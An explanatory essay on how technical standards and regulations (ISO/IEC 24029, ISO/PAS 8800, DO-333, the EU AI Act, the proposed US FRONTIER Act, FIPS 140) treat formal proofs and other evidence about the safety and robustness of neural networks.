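A technical standard is a document in which a committee of specialists agrees on terms, tests or requirements. In ISO documents, "shall" marks something that anyone claiming to follow the standard must do, and "should" marks a recommendation. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a customer requires it. Chin, Raho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* that a government can make a standard legally binding by citing it in legislation.

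The EU's method is milder because companies don't have to follow the standards. Its product laws set general requirements, and the European Commission asks private standards bodies, such as CEN and CENELEC, to work out the technical details. If the Commission is satisfied with the resulting standard, it cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows this "harmonised standard" then has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume it meets the parts of the law that the standard covers. A company that doesn't follow the standard can show by other means that it complies.

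If a harmonised standard named a certain kind of proof as sufficient, a supplier with such a proof would have to show little else. Without such a standard, the supplier has to persuade each authority that the proof is relevant.

### The ISO/IEC robustness series

Part 2 of ISO/IEC 24029, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is the standard that deals most directly with proofs about networks. In its procedure, engineers define the system mathematically, state a requirement and apply a formal method. The result is a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer, which verifiers report as "unknown".

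One example of local robustness is the requirement that a picture of a car still be classified as a car when rotated by up to 5 degrees. Global properties, which hold for every possible input, are easier to state when each input has a clear meaning, as in aircraft collision avoidance.

Several of the binding clauses concern how to state a claim. Anyone checking that a network's output stays the same has to define the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the expected property. Anyone comparing two networks this way has to use the same task, input range and objective for both. These rules are modest but useful, because calling a network "formally verified" means very little without these details.

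ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes a methodology but sets no minimum level of robustness for a network. An engineer could follow it faithfully and prove robustness only for input changes too small to matter. A hospital that required compliance in a contract would get a well-described analysis, but possibly an inconclusive one.

The standard is also optimistic about formal methods, describing them as applicable to all types of neural network while acknowledging problems of scale. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) is much more cautious. It says that verification lags the best perception networks by orders of magnitude in scale, and that scaling existing methods to give meaningful safety guarantees is infeasible for foundation models, the large general models behind chatbots. Verifiers have improved since then. The report lists networks the size of VGG-16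 as a challenge, and the winner of the 2026 competition answered every question about VGG-16, although some of the questions were very narrow.

ISO/IEC published part 1, an overview of existing methods, as a technical report in 2021. Part 3 covers statistical methods, which are the only practical option for most large networks. National standards bodies finished voting on the draft of part 3 in April 2026.

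### Cars and aircraft

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on the safety of AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less agreement than a full international standard and lasts six years at most. ISO/PAS 8800 requires an assurance argument, which is a reasoned case, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. That evidence can include mathematical proofs as well as tests, simulations and data from the road.

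The older ISO 26262, which covers conventional vehicle electronics and software, is more explicit. It sorts safety requirements into four levels according to the risk if they fail, and recommends formal verification of software units at the top two. Its strongest rating is "highly recommended", which it doesn't give formal verification at any level.

Aviation has the clearest rule for replacing tests with proofs. DO-178C, the standard that American and European regulators accept for aircraft software, has had a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, since 2011. Developers who use it must show that their method is sound and justify their assumptions, and they must still run some tests on the real hardware. Airbus had already replaced some tests of individual pieces of code with proofs on the A380.

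This arrangement is hard to apply to neural networks. DO-178C expects engineers to trace each requirement to particular code and to check that their tests exercise all the code. A single input may run every line of a neural network's code, but the weights determine the behaviour that matters.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is working on rules for machine-learning systems. In its nonbinding 2024 guidance, EASA treats formal methods as one possible way to show that a trained model is stable and robust. It had earlier tested these methods with Collins Aerospace on a neural network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write much of the industry's technical guidance, have been preparing a joint standard on aircraft systems that use machine learning.

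| Document | Role of formal proof | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-1 | Described | Technical report, 2021 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Described in detail, with rules for stating claims | International standard, 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | None, as it covers statistics | Draft, voting closed April 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (road vehicles) | Accepted as evidence | Published December 2024 |
| DO-333 (ordinary aircraft software) | Accepted in place of some tests | In use since 2011 |
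| EASA guidance on machine learning | Accepted as one method | Guidance 2024, first regulatory proposal November 2025 |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Optional | Still a draft at the end of 2025 |

### What the EU AI Act requires

Cars and aircraft have their own EU safety laws, so most of the AI Act doesn't apply to them directly. The Act's robustness rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants and AI in medical devices.

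Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Suppliers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how they measured it. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the Act suggests backups and fail-safe plans for this. They must also have suitable protection against attacks such as manipulated inputs. The article sets no numerical thresholds and doesn't mention formal proof.

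A proof about the vancomycin controller might partly satisfy these rules. The theorem that the drug never exceeds a safe concentration would be strong evidence about one danger, provided the model of the body is realistic. It would not establish how accurately the network doses patients or cover cases where an attacker has altered a patient's recorded weight.

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn "appropriate" into something engineers can check, but they are late. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025. It later extended the deadline to August 2025, and the two bodies missed both dates. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the missing standards were one reason the EU postponed the rules. The rules for uses such as recruitment now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products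 from 2 August 2028.

One harmonised standard, on quality management (how a company organises its work), came out in October 2026. The standard on accuracy and robustness is still in development. The Commission hasn't requested standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It points companies to a code of practice instead, but following the code doesn't give them a presumption of conformity.

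The Commission's criteria for approving a standard would suit mathematical evidence fairly well. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product, not the maker's competence. A certificate that anyone can recheck meets the reproducibility criterion better than most tests do. Ruling out arbitrary choices is harder, because the committee would have to decide which changes to an input matter and how large they may be, and it could not derive those decisions from a theorem.

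### Verification organisations in the United States

In American proposals, "verification" usually means outside inspection. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, would have the Department of Commerce license independent verification organisations (IVOs) to assess the largest AI developers.

The bill would require developers with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an auditor every year to check that they follow it. Developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending would also have to hire an IVO to judge whether their plan and safeguards are good enough. The IVO would report to the government and the developer at least every six months, and its assessment would include models the developer uses only internally.

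To get a licence, an IVO would have to be independent of the AI industry and submit its proposed benchmarks, metrics and methods. These could include formal proofs, and probably should for some of the software around the models. But the overall test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and no formal verifier could use that as a specification. Catastrophic risks are defined as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

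Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a body like FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers on behalf of their own industry. AI companies would pay for it and volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Taylor, who wants public government tests instead, objects that this would put the measurement inside the institutions being measured.

The bill partly addresses that objection by making assessment compulsory for the largest companies and letting the government revoke an IVO's licence. Developers still choose which IVO to hire, so an IVO known to be strict might lose clients to a more lenient one. However, an IVO could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the weakness and the developer had failed to fix it.

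Publishing a certificate would reduce reliance on reputation, because other people could check the claim themselves. That works only for claims precise enough to prove, so most of an IVO's report would still depend on judgement.

### When evidence crosses a border

A company that sells in several countries may have to satisfy different rules in each. Rules also vary within the United States, and Faveri and colleagues give many examples. New York City requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools no more than a year before use. Thirteen states had issued executive orders about government use of AI by January 2025, and those orders don't define AI consistently.

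Counting laws and standards gives good evidence that there are many rules, but weaker evidence that they conflict, because two laws can differ in wording and still accept the same test report. The count also doesn't show what the differences cost a company.

Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is a clearer example of evidence that doesn't transfer. The Commission decided that following the standard does not satisfy the AI Act's rule on quality management. The two define "risk" differently, and their management systems have different purposes. A certified company therefore can't rely on its certification alone in the EU.

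Chin and colleagues compared the UK, South Korea, China and Singapore in three areas: self-driving vehicles, education and cross-border data. They warn that shared vocabulary isn't enough, because even words such as "privacy" and "security" have no universally accepted definitions. They recommend a global benchmark for AI safety and more consistent rules on who is liable when a self-driving vehicle causes harm. The Chinese AI company SenseTime funded the study, which was carried out through the United Nations University.

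One proposed remedy is mutual reciprocity. Countries can use a similar idea, mutual recognition, to accept one another's test results or certificates without adopting identical laws. Chin and colleagues describe legal interoperability as a "third way" between fragmented rules and uniform ones.

A proof should be unusually easy for other countries to recognise, because its validity doesn't depend on who checks it. But a valid proof may not meet every country's requirements. If one country requires an image classifier to be robust to changes of two colour steps and another requires eight, a proof must cover eight steps to satisfy both. Applying the stricter rule everywhere has a drawback, because training a network to withstand larger changes makes it less accurate on unaltered images.

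Even under a common computer security standard, countries may not have to accept each other's mathematical evidence. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, has seven assurance levels, and the seventh requires a formally verified design. The main international agreement normally obliges its members to recognise certificates only up to level 2, though some European countries go higher for products such as smart cards. A country that can't repeat a demanding evaluation has to trust the foreign laboratory. Machine-checkable proofs could reduce this reliance because the country could run the checker itself, but it would still have to review the specification and assumptions.

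### INSPIRE

The EU's INSPIRE directive of 2007 was meant to make environmental data from different member states work together. *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a warning about rigid rules. INSPIRE's specifications were designed for fixed datasets, but sensors that send continuous readings later became common. The Netherlands had to build costly software to connect its air-quality systems, and the directive's structured data format didn't suit machine learning models that needed unstructured inputs. In its evaluation, the European Parliament criticised the "overly prescriptive metadata requirements" for discouraging private companies.

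An equivalent mistake in AI would be a law requiring a particular proof method for plain ReLU networks. Such a law would have been of little help with transformers, though it might have looked sensible in 2018.

Faveri and colleagues contrast INSPIRE with NanoDefine, a project that helped regulators decide what counts as a nanomaterial. Its software let users add new measurement methods, and it still worked when the Commission revised the definition. They also praise the telegraph convention of 1865, in which twenty nations agreed on common rules before incompatible systems became established.

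NanoDefine suggests that one way to agree early without locking in a bad choice is to specify what must be measured but allow new methods of measuring it. Four historical cases are too few to show how often this works.

### Buying AI the way governments buy encryption

Taylor's model for government purchasing is FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software components that encrypt data and manage keys. NIST has run the validation programme with Canada's cybersecurity authorities since 1995. Accredited private laboratories test each module, government reviewers check the laboratory's report, and NIST publishes the certificate.

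A legal requirement created the market for validated cryptographic modules. Federal agencies must use them when they protect sensitive information with cryptography, and NIST treats unvalidated encryption as providing no protection. Companies that want federal customers therefore have a strong reason to pay for testing.

The programme is workable because a laboratory can say exactly what the right answer is. AES, the most widely used encryption standard, turns a key and a block of 128 bits into another block of 128 bits. In one of its published examples, written in hexadecimal, the inputs and output are:

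```
key:     000102030405060708090a0b0c0d0e0f
input:   00112233445566778899aabbccddeeff
output:  69c4e0d86a7b0430d8cdb78070b4c55a
```

A product is wrong if it returns anything other than the expected output. The module also has a defined boundary, so the laboratory knows which parts it is testing. A general AI model has neither a single correct output nor a defined boundary. A request for medical advice, for example, has many good answers, experts may disagree about which answers are good, and the effect of an answer depends on who reads it.

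Even for encryption, the specification covers less than buyers might think. The AES specification defines what the cipher computes, but nobody has proved that AES is unbreakable. Confidence in it comes from decades of public attempts to break it. In 2017, researchers found that a software library in widely used security chips generated RSA keys with a hidden structure, which made some of them practical to crack. Some of those chips had FIPS 140 certificates. The keys encrypted and decrypted correctly, so an ordinary test of those functions would not have revealed the problem.

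Validation is also slow. In the mid-2020s it commonly took one to two years, much of it spent waiting for government reviewers. NIST has been trying to automate parts of the process. A certificate covers particular versions of a module, so a company that fixes a security bug may have to either ship the fix unvalidated or hold it back until the new version is validated.

Taylor estimates that AI companies release new models about every six months. If validation took 18 months, a model would be three generations old by the time agencies could buy it. Retraining would raise the same problem as a security fix.

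FIPS 140 is therefore a better template for buying certain components than for buying general AI models. An agency could require a proof that an AI agent's runtime monitor never lets payments exceed a daily limit, or that software keeps customers' data separate under stated assumptions. These components have precise specifications and need not change with every new model. For the model itself, the agency could require test evidence and a clear account of what remains uncertain.

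### Do standards protect weak methods and large companies?

FIPS 140 also shows how a standard can keep a weak method in use. In 2006, NIST standardised Dual_EC_DRBG, a way of generating random numbers for cryptography. A year later, two researchers at Microsoft showed that whoever had chosen its constants might be able to predict its output. NIST didn't advise against using it until 2013, and withdrew it the year after.

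In AI, local robustness to small pixel changes is the method most at risk of becoming entrenched. It is easy to specify, verifiers are good at it, and a committee looking for a reproducible test would naturally choose it. But the National Academies report notes that changes in weather matter more in most safety applications, and that these often can't be described as simple pixel changes. A supplier could spend its whole verification budget on passing the official test and still have a product that fails in fog.

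Standards can require evidence without fixing the method. A standard could require the supplier to name the conditions that matter, such as fog, and accept a proof, a statistical test or a verified backup system, depending on what is possible. Expiry dates also help, and under the FRONTIER Act an IVO would lose its licence if technical progress made its methods obsolete. But this flexibility gives companies less of the certainty they want from a standard, because the more methods an authority accepts, the more it has to judge whether each one is good enough.

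Large companies can also shape standards by sending more people to the meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained that they dominate JTC 21, the committee writing the AI Act's standards. In a January 2025 letter to the group, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that industry supplied most of the participants and defended this by saying that standards are highly technical. It later cited a March 2025 questionnaire, according to which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee.

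Outsiders can't easily tell which picture is right. The committee's online platform shows which national standards body appointed each expert but not who employs them, and an "independent" expert may be a consultant with industry clients. The European Ombudsman's decision *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (November 2026) found no maladministration by the Commission but suggested ways for it to encourage more openness. Adach (2026) reports in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that the Commission has also proposed a regulation to replace the EU's 2012 law on standardisation.

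Smaller organisations have some influence. An association of small businesses leads the working group responsible for the quality-management standard, the only one finished so far. The EU gives that association and three others, representing consumers, trade unions and environmental groups, a total of about €4.2 million a year for their work on all kinds of standards. They still report that the length and cost of the process make it hard to take part.

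Mathematical evidence could reduce or increase the advantage of large companies, depending on what a standard requires. A start-up with a small controller can run a free verifier and submit a certificate whose validity doesn't depend on the company's reputation. If the standard required hours of computation for each of thousands of test images, or a formal-methods team to write every specification, the largest companies would find it much easier to comply than start-ups would.
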